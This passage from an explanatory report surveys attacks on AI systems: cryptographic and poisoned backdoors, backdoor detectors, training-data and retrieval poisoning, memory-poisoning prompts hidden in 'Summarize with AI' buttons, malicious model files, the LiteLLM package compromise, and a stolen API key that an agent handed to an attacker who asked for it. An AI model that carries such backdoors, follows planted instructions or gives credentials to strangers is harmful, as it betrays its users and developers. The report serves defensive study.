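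If either account is right, opacity and vulnerability are linked partly because they share a cause. People can't see fragile features, and superposition makes it hard to tell what any single part of a network represents, so either would make a model hard to explain as well as easy to fool. Ilyas and colleagues add that as long as a model relies on fragile features, no explanation of its answers can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Better explanation tools would then not be enough, and developers would have to train the model differently.

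### Backdoors that testing can't find

Fragile features arise by accident, but attackers plant backdoors deliberately and can design them to survive inspection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice.

In one of their methods, which works on any model, the attacker adds a digital signature checker to the model. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. In the bank's case, a valid signature hidden in minor details of an application would reverse the model's decision. Without a valid signature, the model behaves exactly like the original. A tester with only black-box access would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. Someone with white-box access might notice the checker.

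Another method hides the backdoor even from a tester who can see the parameters and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. A defender would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve to tell these from genuine random numbers.

The proof of white-box hiding covers only two kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, an older technique that applies many random wave functions to the data before fitting a linear model. The secrecy of its backdoor depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The other is a neural network with a single hidden layer, where secrecy depends on the difficulty of finding certain faint patterns in random data. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the method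 extends to other popular ways of training models and whether these white-box backdoors can survive further training, although they showed that the signature kind can.

A customer could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. That might work for a customer who only rents computing power, but it is much harder if the company also chooses how to train the model.

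A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an untrusted program that adds numbers. Suppose it works on a scale that returns to 0 after 99, and an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 2 + 3. The user picks a random number, say 40, and asks for 2 + 40 and 3 − 40. The answers are 42 and 63, and the program adds them to get 5. The attacker can't predict which sums the user will ask for, so the user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

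The trick works because the answer to one sum can be worked out from the answers to others. The paper proves similar results for models whose correct answers closely match certain simple functions, such as linear ones. Recognising a face or answering a question has no known structure of that kind.

Backdoors planted only through poisoned data are easier to recover than Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' theorem might suggest. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on training examples. If those examples teach the model when to misbehave, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can train another model to learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

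Kaneko tested this on four language models. For a secret rule that depended on a single number in a list of 16, the attackers' models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When a rule combined all 16 numbers in a complicated way, both sides did no better than chance. Defenders also need examples that set off the backdoor, and may have none until someone has used it, so the result is most useful for investigating an attack that has already happened.

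### What detectors can find

According to *ToxScreen* (2026), detection research has often given defenders unrealistic help, such as a clean copy of the suspect model for comparison. Someone who has downloaded a model usually has no such copy and no idea what the trigger is.

Language models also have far more possible answers than classifiers. If a model labels reviews positive or negative, a detector can check both answers. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁵ possible five-token answers, far too many to try. Shen, Cheng and colleagues built a scanner called BAIT that tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen response without first finding the trigger. But *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that BAIT missed backdoors triggered by input length rather than particular words.

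Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoors without needing a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger. Language models tend to memorise training data, including the examples that taught them the backdoor, and certain formatting markers can make a model repeat fragments of those examples. The scanner tests whether any fragment acts like a trigger, which would draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable. An approximate trigger often works, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact wording.

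Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and deliberately backdoored language models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It reports that the scanner works and raises few false alarms, but the announcement gives no rates for either. Microsoft also says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response, and should be only one of several defences.

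A more flexible trigger may be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive interest in a fictional series, such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times, and only one of the texts related to the backdoor. They were promoting a different detection method and tested only the idea that a backdoored model reveals its trigger, not Microsoft's whole scanner. Still, a defender relying on sampling alone would have found very little evidence of the backdoor.

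A detector can also mistake unusual training for a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for backdoors in the changes that further training makes to a model's parameters. The method initially flagged two of six clean models, both trained in smaller steps than the rest. Adjusting for the size of the parameter changes removed both false alarms, and the method still found every backdoored model in the test.

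False alarms matter less if the defender can check them quickly. *TokenScanner* (2026) examines small add-ons that change what an image generator produces. It found 97% of the backdoored add-ons but also flagged 11% of the clean ones. It also lists likely triggers, and the real trigger was among the top five in 99% of cases. A defender can try all five and see whether the pictures change.

Other methods monitor a model's internal activity while people use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a simple classifier that used this activity to detect prompts containing the trigger for a language model's backdoor. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, it scored the triggered prompt higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers built it without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. An owner could therefore block a triggered request without knowing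 how the backdoor worked, at least if an attacker's backdoor behaved like the researchers' own.

Understanding a model's internals may eventually allow more precise repairs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made language models switch from English to French or German, using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into individual features. The activity of some features indicated almost perfectly whether the trigger was present, but those features didn't necessarily control the change of language. Suppressing certain other features did reduce the switching. A defender who removed only the features that indicated the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.

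Explanations of a model's answers aren't always reliable evidence of an attack. *eXIAA* (2025) describes attacks that change the explanation without changing the answer. An owner who uses explanations to investigate suspicious decisions could then look at the wrong part of the input.

### Readable models and helpful explanations

Early spam filters suggest that opacity is not the main reason for attacks, because anyone could read these models and they were not much safer. A simple spam filter is a linear classifier with a weight for each word. Suppose a message scores 3 and the filter blocks anything above zero. Adding seven words like "meeting", each worth −0.5, lowers the score to −0.5 and gets the message through. This is the good word attack described earlier, and the filter's owner can see exactly why it works.

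Spammers attacked such filters anyway. In *Adversarial Classification*, a talk on work with Nilesh Dalvi and others, Domingos (2004) said that a classifier's performance could fall rapidly once adversaries learned to defeat it. The only remedy at the time was to keep rebuilding the classifier by hand. In 2005 Lowd and Meek showed that spammers didn't need to see a linear filter's weights, because they could learn enough about them by sending test messages.

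Even after reading the weights, the owner had no easy fix, because "meeting" is more common in legitimate mail and ignoring it would make the filter less accurate. The word is a fragile feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, except that anyone can see it.

Explanations can also help the attacker. In the earlier example, an attacker needed three queries to copy a lender's model with two inputs. Suppose the lender also tells applicants how much each input counts. An applicant with inputs (1, 1) gets a total of 1.5 and learns that the weights are 2 and −1. The constant must then be 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, so one query reveals the whole model. For more complicated models, explanations reveal less but can still save queries, according to the review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

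Explanations can help with evasion too. In *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025), researchers used existing explanation tools to build attacks on models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Such a tool might show that "dull" had the most influence on a negative judgement, so an attacker would know to replace that word first. Withholding explanations gives only limited protection. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, notes that attackers can sometimes work out the explanations themselves.

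### How slower repairs could lead to more attacks

The records of real attacks described earlier contain no evidence that attackers choose models because they are hard to explain. Opacity could still increase the number of attacks by delaying repairs. If attackers use a flaw ten times a day, a repair that takes a month instead of three days allows 300 attacks instead of 30.

Slow repairs can also make an attack worth developing. In the earlier example, an attack costs $15,000 to develop, and each attempt costs $5 and brings in $10 on average. The attacker needs 3,000 attempts to recover the development cost, which takes 30 days at 100 attempts a day. The attacker therefore has a financial reason to start if they expect the flaw to stay open for three months, but not if they expect the owner to repair it within two weeks.

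Nobody has measured how much of the delay comes from opacity. Opacity probably matters most for backdoors, because the owners of a backdoored model may not know there is anything to repair. It matters less for prompt injection, since researchers already know that the weakness comes from mixing instructions and data, and developers still haven't removed it. A tool that showed which text a model was following might help developers block some injections.

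The timing also suggests that opacity contributed little to the recent growth in attacks. Image classifiers were opaque for years before prompt injection spread, yet there was no documented wave of criminals evading them.

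## Training data and retrieved documents

In the bank example, the company that trained the model also planted the backdoor. An attacker without that access can still influence a model through the text it is trained on or retrieves, because much of that text comes from web pages that anyone can write.

Developers, or organisations such as Common Crawl, copy billions of web pages. Software extracts the text and filters out duplicates, spam and other poor material. The developer trains the model on what remains, a stage called pretraining. The developer then fine-tunes it on a smaller set of examples that teach it to answer questions, refuse some requests and use tools. Once in use, the model may search the web or a company's files before it answers, and some assistants also store notes about each user.

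Outsiders can add text to this chain at several points. Anyone can publish a page, or comment on someone else's, and hope that a crawler copies it. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach because developers usually choose or commission it themselves. Outsiders can also get text into search results if their page ranks well, or into an assistant's notes if they can get it to save a sentence. Deleting a false web page keeps it out of future searches but does not change a model already trained on a copy.

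### Datasets that changed after someone had checked them

Data poisoning researchers used to assume that an attacker could alter part of a training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated how an outsider could do this and found that some large image collections were easy to alter.

These collections contain captions and web addresses instead of pictures, partly because of storage costs and copyright. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million image addresses, and everyone who uses the list has to download the pictures themselves. The pictures may have been harmless when the maintainers compiled the list, but whoever owns an address can change what it shows, and anyone can buy a domain name after it expires.

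At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for no more than $60 a year. The researchers showed that far fewer would have been enough by replacing 1,000 pictures in a private copy of the data and training a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the label they wanted 60% of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

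Developers train models on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia made twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but an attacker who changed an article just before it was copied could get the change into the snapshot before anyone reversed it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that this could have worked for 6.5% of English articles. They did not account for the limits and bans that Wikipedia would probably have imposed on anyone making so many edits.

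After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the image collections added a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the picture changes. The most popular download tool can now check the hashes and discard pictures that don't match. This blocks the attack but also discards many harmless pictures, because website owners often resize or re-encode images. In one collection of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three collections released after the warning had no hashes.

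Carlini and colleagues also checked two of the collections for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain trick. The only suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator who was using it to show adverts.

### Why the number of documents matters more than the percentage

A language model's training data is much larger than these image lists, so an attacker needs to know how much of it to poison. Earlier experiments measured this amount as a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. Most of these researchers worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute.

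Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a long run of nonsense. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write nonsense whenever a prompt contained the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size.

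The larger models had also trained on far more clean text. Souly and colleagues followed a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, and their 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens altogether:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Tokens in 250 poisoned documents | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
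| Documents needed to poison 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

Because the number of poisoned documents needed is fixed, a bigger training set doesn't force an attacker to plant more than 250, and it offers more places to put them. If the percentage had decided the outcome, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the small model would have needed about 5,400 for the large one, and developers could have relied on bigger training sets to make poisoning harder.

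The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Developers often hire outside contractors to produce fine-tuning data, and the researchers note that an attacker could be among them.

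Clean text probably offers little protection because it hardly ever contains the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the attacker's rule. It can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a fresh copy of the model on those lists, which contained no German words, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, a newly trained copy answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

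Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the name with the number task, so either one could be the cause of the German. The clean lists contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the likely cause. A developer who tested a suspicious file by training a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however many clean ones the researchers added.

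Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted training text affected a model's general ability to predict ordinary text. The damage rose with the corrupted share of the data. Someone who wanted to make a model worse at everything would therefore have to plant more documents as training sets grew, rather than a fixed number.

### From 250 documents to a useful attack

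Anthropic itself describes the behaviours in the 250-document study, such as writing nonsense on command, as low-stakes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the study doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German.

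Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on the earlier study, examined both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, including some poisoned ones, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on Anthropic's machines, so the attacker wouldn't have to send the agent anything.

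With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the malicious command on 92.7% of the prompts that contained such a path, and the smallest (0.6 billion) on 13.1%. The backdoor had therefore survived clean fine-tuning. It worked best when the poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, like a technical note. With documents that imitated chat transcripts, which a filter could spot more easily, the largest model produced the command only 3.2% of the time.

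These rates count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of working, the measured rate would be

1 − 0.93³² ≈ 90%

An attacker who expects thousands of people to use the agent may accept a low chance of success each time, but the 92.7% figure doesn't mean that the agent nearly always obeyed.

The amount of poisoned text needed is a bigger obstacle. In this experiment, 0.1% of the training text was about 500,000 documents. The researchers also tried 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the earlier study, with a rare string of characters as the trigger. In a single training run, the largest model then produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts each. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of training text for every model, so they did not retest whether the number of poisoned documents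 or their percentage matters. But their results suggest that a useful backdoor may take far more than 250 documents.

The attacker also has to get those documents past the crawler and the filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of pages from Common Crawl. About 71.9% of comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of the pages then passed the filters:

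0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who tried pages at random would need to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. One who skipped pages without comments would need to post only about 6,300 comments, which an automated program could easily do.

The real number is probably higher, because Graf and colleagues inserted their comments into stored copies of pages, where moderators could not delete them as spam. Their comments were about 38 words long, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough. Some developers now have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the nonsense text needed for the simplest backdoor but left about two-thirds of false claims intact.

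Graf and colleagues then trained models on small amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. The models came to prefer the favoured company, but fine-tuning reduced this bias, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues instead found that larger models were more vulnerable after fine-tuning. The difference may arise because fine-tuning corrects a general bias better than a rule that applies only when a trigger appears, but nobody has tested that explanation. None of these pretraining experiments used a model with more than 13 billion parameters, so how the largest commercial models would respond is unknown.

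### Propaganda in the training data

The best-documented real case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a report by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found 37 of the network's English articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab believes the network almost certainly exists to influence language models.

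Developers filter the archive before training on it, so DFRLab also tested whether a model had memorized propaganda. It gave the opening sentence of an article to Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released publicly, and checked whether the model continued with the original text. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT that made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The same test recovered nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab could not test most of the Pravda articles because they appeared after the model's training data ended.

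Some campaigns fail for simple technical reasons. Many sites in Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese public relations firms, load their text with JavaScript. Common Crawl's software doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved empty pages.

The test shows that propaganda can get through a large developer's filters, but DFRLab goes further than its evidence when it says that training data has "already been compromised". RT may have written the article only for human readers, and a model that can recite an article from its first line won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when someone asks about Ukraine. It is still unknown whether the Pravda network has changed any model's answers through training.

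### Poisoning the documents a model looks up

A propagandist who tries to plant text in training data may wait a year for the next model and never learn whether the text was included. Poisoning the documents that a model retrieves while answering a question works much faster.

In a typical system, software uses an embedding model, like the OpenAI and Cohere ones described earlier, to find the documents closest in meaning to the question, and gives them to the language model. As *ToxicRAG* (2026) explains, a planted document must both reach the top of the search results and change the answer:

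P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes, if retrieved)

If the search finds a malicious document 60% of the time, and the document changes the answer in half of those cases, the attack succeeds 30% of the time. The document doesn't have to contain instructions, as a prompt injection would. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of a page that repeats the terms of a scientific question and adds misleading text. Even if the model ignores the false claims, the page may have displaced a reliable one from the search results.

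The search method strongly affects whether planted documents are retrieved. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested an attack that used gradients to tune planted documents to a search by meaning. In 50 trials with posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, the search returned the planted documents together 38% of the time. Combining it with an ordinary keyword search reduced the rate to zero.

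A combined search ranks each document by a weighted average:

score = α × meaning score + (1 − α) × keyword score

A planted document might score 0.9 for meaning but only 0.1 for keywords, while a legitimate one scores 0.8 and 0.7. The planted document ranks higher on meaning alone. With α at 0.5, which weights the two scores equally, it ranks lower, scoring 0.5 against 0.75. In the experiment, the defence worked at every weighting tested between 0.3 and 0.7.

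Zero successes in 50 trials is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and an attacker who knew about the keyword search could add the right keywords. Similarly, *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that splitting documents into pieces and then ranking the results a second time weakened earlier attacks, but that an attack designed with those steps in mind did much better.

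Laboratory success rates can also be misleading because the tests usually involve a single attacker, as *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) notes. If ten shoe shops plant pages to win the same recommendation, most will fail.

### Steering recommendations

In 2026 a BBC reporter claimed in a post on his own website that he was a champion hot-dog eater. Within 24 hours, major chatbots and AI search services were repeating it as fact, according to India TV News' *AI chatbots can be manipulated with fake content, Google tightens rules*. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) describes a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products.

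The hot-dog claim was an easy test because hardly any other page would have mentioned the reporter's eating record. The deodorant example is more worrying because ChatGPT had plenty of information about real brands to draw on. Google has since revised its spam policy to state that manipulating AI search results breaks its rules.

Fraudulent shops also appear in chatbots' answers. Podqi, a company that sells intellectual property protection, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands. Landymore's *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (2026) reports that risky websites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included one, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it. Nearly 9% of the 6,795 answers included a risky site, according to Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping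 through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns*, so roughly 5% of all the answers recommended one.

This doesn't show that anyone attacked the chatbots. Fraudsters were copying shops to catch search engine users long before chatbots could browse, and a chatbot that searches the web will find the same copies. Just over half of the 718 domains that Podqi flagged were inactive, but a fraudster could buy an expired domain, as an attacker could have bought the expired image addresses.

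Another case shows how readily people suspect poisoned training data. Ask Silver, a service that checks for scams, found ChatGPT recommending copies of the website of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer that went into administration in January 2026. Someone at Ask Silver said malicious training data might be responsible, according to Landymore in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams*. Web search is a simpler explanation, because the official site no longer exists and a convincing copy may be the closest match for the name.

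### Poisoning an assistant's memory

Many assistants now save facts about a user and use them in later conversations. A false entry that an attacker adds to this memory can affect answers for months without any change to the model.

Microsoft (2026) found companies attempting this with "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarise the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that description of the company, it may favour the company when the user later asks for advice on, say, accounting software. This is both prompt injection and data poisoning, since the injected instruction makes the assistant store data that it will look up later.

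Microsoft reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real companies trying to promote themselves, including health and finance businesses and a security vendor. Microsoft did not report how many of these attempts changed an assistant's memory or a later recommendation. It says results varied between assistants and several methods no longer work on its own Copilot. Users can read their assistant's saved memories and delete suspicious ones.

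Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including CiteMET, a software package that adds such buttons to a website. This is stronger evidence for the public-tools explanation than anything known about the research toolkits, because people seem to be using these tools for the purpose their makers advertise. But Microsoft gives no figures from before the tools appeared, so its claim that they explain the rapid spread is untested. Writing the prompt takes only seconds, so the tools may have done more to popularise the idea than to make it easier to carry out.

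Companies also have a reason to try, since they already spend money to appear higher in search results, and first place is worth more when an assistant gives one recommendation instead of a page of links. A marketer can publish a page, ask a chatbot about the product the next day and revise the page if the answer is disappointing. Someone trying to influence training data doesn't get that feedback, which may be why the clearest real cases involve search results and memory.

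## Shared models, software packages and cloud services

Besides text, most AI products depend on outsiders for models, software and computers. An attacker who gets control of one of these may not need to fool the model.

A company that builds an assistant to answer customers' emails may write only a small part of the code itself. To sort emails by topic, its developers might download a small model from Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than two million models, and load it with a free library such as PyTorch. To write the replies, they might rent a larger model through an API. The provider identifies the company by a key, a long password that the software sends with each request, and bills the company for every request made with it. The product runs on a rented cloud server, and another supplier's software monitors it for faults and unusual spending.

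### Model files that can run code

Many developers share trained models as files in pickle, a format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, which can include calls to functions. These calls normally create a table and fill it with the model's parameters, but an attacker can add a call to the function that runs operating system commands. Python follows the instructions as it loads the file, so the attack can succeed before the user runs the model.

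*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a model uploaded to Hugging Face on 27 March 2026. It was presented as a version of the language model Qwen2, which should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was only 10 kilobytes. It contained a single command that connected the victim's computer to the attacker's and let the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The file had 108 downloads in three days, though some of these may have come from automated scanners. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the researchers' report.

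Safer formats such as SafeTensors store the parameters and a description of how to arrange them, with no instructions to run. This prevents the attack above, but a malformed file can still exploit a bug in the program that reads it. Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer, uses GGUF, another format that stores no instructions. In May 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw in how Ollama loaded these files. According to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026), an attacker could use the flaw to read parts of a server's memory, including keys and other users' conversations, with three requests. Ollama had released a fix in February.

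A safer format also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the parameters. It doesn't help either if the developer has agreed to run separate program files that come with the model, as some models require.

### How rare malicious models are

Hugging Face checks uploads with scanners that search model files for functions attackers often use. An attacker can get past such a scanner by using an unlisted function that does the same job, or by compressing the file in a way the scanner can't open. Many harmless models also use functions on the list. When Ali and Case ran four scanners on 10,000 models, the scanners flagged 565 between them. The researchers checked these by hand and found that eight were malicious.

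Ali and Case's detector loads each model on an isolated machine, gives it a sample input and records what the model does, such as opening files or contacting other machines. It found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face between late March and early May 2026, and none among 40,000 on two other sites. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware.

Models labeled "malicious" are often demonstrations. Of the 84 malicious models in a collection that researchers use to test scanners, 16 only print a message. But the detector missed three of the eight malicious models in the smaller sample, so the true number on Hugging Face is probably higher than 41.

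Ali and Case kept scanning until 19 August and found another 105 malicious models among 224,164 uploads. That is a rate of 47 per 100,000, compared with 39 in their earlier scan, and the difference could be due to chance. They classed two of the new models as real-world malware, the same number as in the earlier scan, which covered about half as many uploads. These figures are not good evidence that malicious models became more common during 2026.

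### What happens to flagged models

Protect AI, a security company, keeps a public database of models that its scanners have marked as unsafe. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public GitHub code for the names of the 16,977 Hugging Face models that were in the database in January 2026. They found the names of 3,757 models (22.1%) in at least one repository (code project), and 21,313 appearances across 5,040 repositories in total.

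A flagged model may not be malicious, and a malicious one may never have harmed anyone. If the proportion in Ali and Case's sample (8 of 565) applied here, only about 240 of the 16,977 would be malicious. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different scanners and models. Also, a project may name a model in its code without loading it. The flagged model with the most references was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests.

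The most widely referenced model outside testing classifies text as positive or negative. Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file could run code when loaded. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and Nguyen and colleagues found 594 references to it in 449 repositories. Five of these also distributed ready-to-run software packages that contained the model. It also appeared in 82 small web applications hosted on Hugging Face, where people can use a model without knowing which one it is.

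Other developers had fine-tuned this model into 24 new ones, and only four had switched to SafeTensors. Someone who downloads one of the other 20 may never see the warning about the original. Across the study, flagged models had 419 fine-tuned descendants, of which scanners had flagged 43. Nguyen and colleagues describe how an attack could spread along these routes but don't report an actual case.

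They also searched 1,156 Python files for recurring patterns in how developers use flagged models. None of the patterns checked who had made the model or whether its file had changed. The "if" statements in some of the code decided other matters, such as whether to download the model again. Looking more closely at the most common loading libraries, the researchers found 533 places where code loaded, without protection, a model flagged for a pickle-type problem. The loading function offered no safeguard in 272 of these places, and the developer had left out or turned off an available safeguard in the other 261.

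The absence of checks is not certain, because the method kept only the most frequent patterns for each library and could have missed a check that a few careful developers wrote. The researchers also removed most text values from the code before searching for patterns, which could have hidden cases where a developer specified an exact version of a model.

Even so, developers get much less help with models than with ordinary software packages. Package tools can warn developers about known flaws and record a hash of each package so that installation fails if the contents change. Hugging Face recommends choosing a fixed version of a model, but developers don't have to, and the loading code doesn't warn them if a scanner has flagged the model.

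### The LiteLLM compromise

Attackers also tamper with ordinary software packages. LiteLLM is a free Python library that lets a program send requests to many companies' models. It has more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages.

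The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security tool that scans software for weaknesses. They had broken into Trivy a few days earlier, and LiteLLM's developers ran it automatically when preparing new versions. VPN Central's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise* reports that the company that maintains LiteLLM traced the break-in to that step. The attackers then used a stolen password-like token to publish their own versions under LiteLLM's name.

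The malicious code searched for cloud passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and files in which developers often keep API keys. A mistake in the second version made it keep launching copies of itself until a researcher's machine crashed. The crash led researchers at the company FutureSearch to discover the attack 69 minutes after the first malicious upload, according to the timeline in Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. Without the mistake, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

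PyPI no longer offers either version. The security company Sonatype advised anyone who had installed them to replace every password and key on the machine, and said that rebuilding it from scratch might be safest, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. The number of victims is hard to estimate. LiteLLM is downloaded 95 million times a month, or about 130,000 times an hour, but one company's automated systems can account for thousands of those downloads, and many such systems are set to install a specific older version.

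### Model servers open to the internet

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting makes it accept them from anywhere, and Ollama doesn't ask for a password. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security research team SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days.

Far fewer servers were open at any one time. The scans found 36% of them only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Many were on home internet connections, whose addresses often change, so the total may count some machines more than once. About 48% advertised that their models could use tools, which could let a stranger do more than generate text, depending on what the owner had connected.

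SentinelLABS measured only how many servers were open, but *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) provides evidence of attacks. The security company Pillar, where Cohen and Fogel work, put decoy AI servers online and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. The attackers searched for open model servers, checked that they worked and sold access to them. The sessions show that criminals were looking for AI servers in particular, but not how many people were involved, because one attacker can produce thousands of sessions.

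### Stolen keys and million-dollar bills

Attackers who want better models than those on open servers can steal a key and run a commercial model at someone else's expense. Security companies call this LLMjacking. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published an unusually detailed account of a theft from its own systems.

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a page that required a Google login. AI had written the web application, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login check. An attacker found the page, asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. Over the next three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access.

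METR didn't notice the theft sooner because its normal work also involves huge numbers of requests and frequent error messages. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so no large bill arrived, and the key had no spending limit. After discovering the theft, METR shut down the server, replaced the keys and added spending alerts where it could. It found no sign that the attacker had reached sensitive information.

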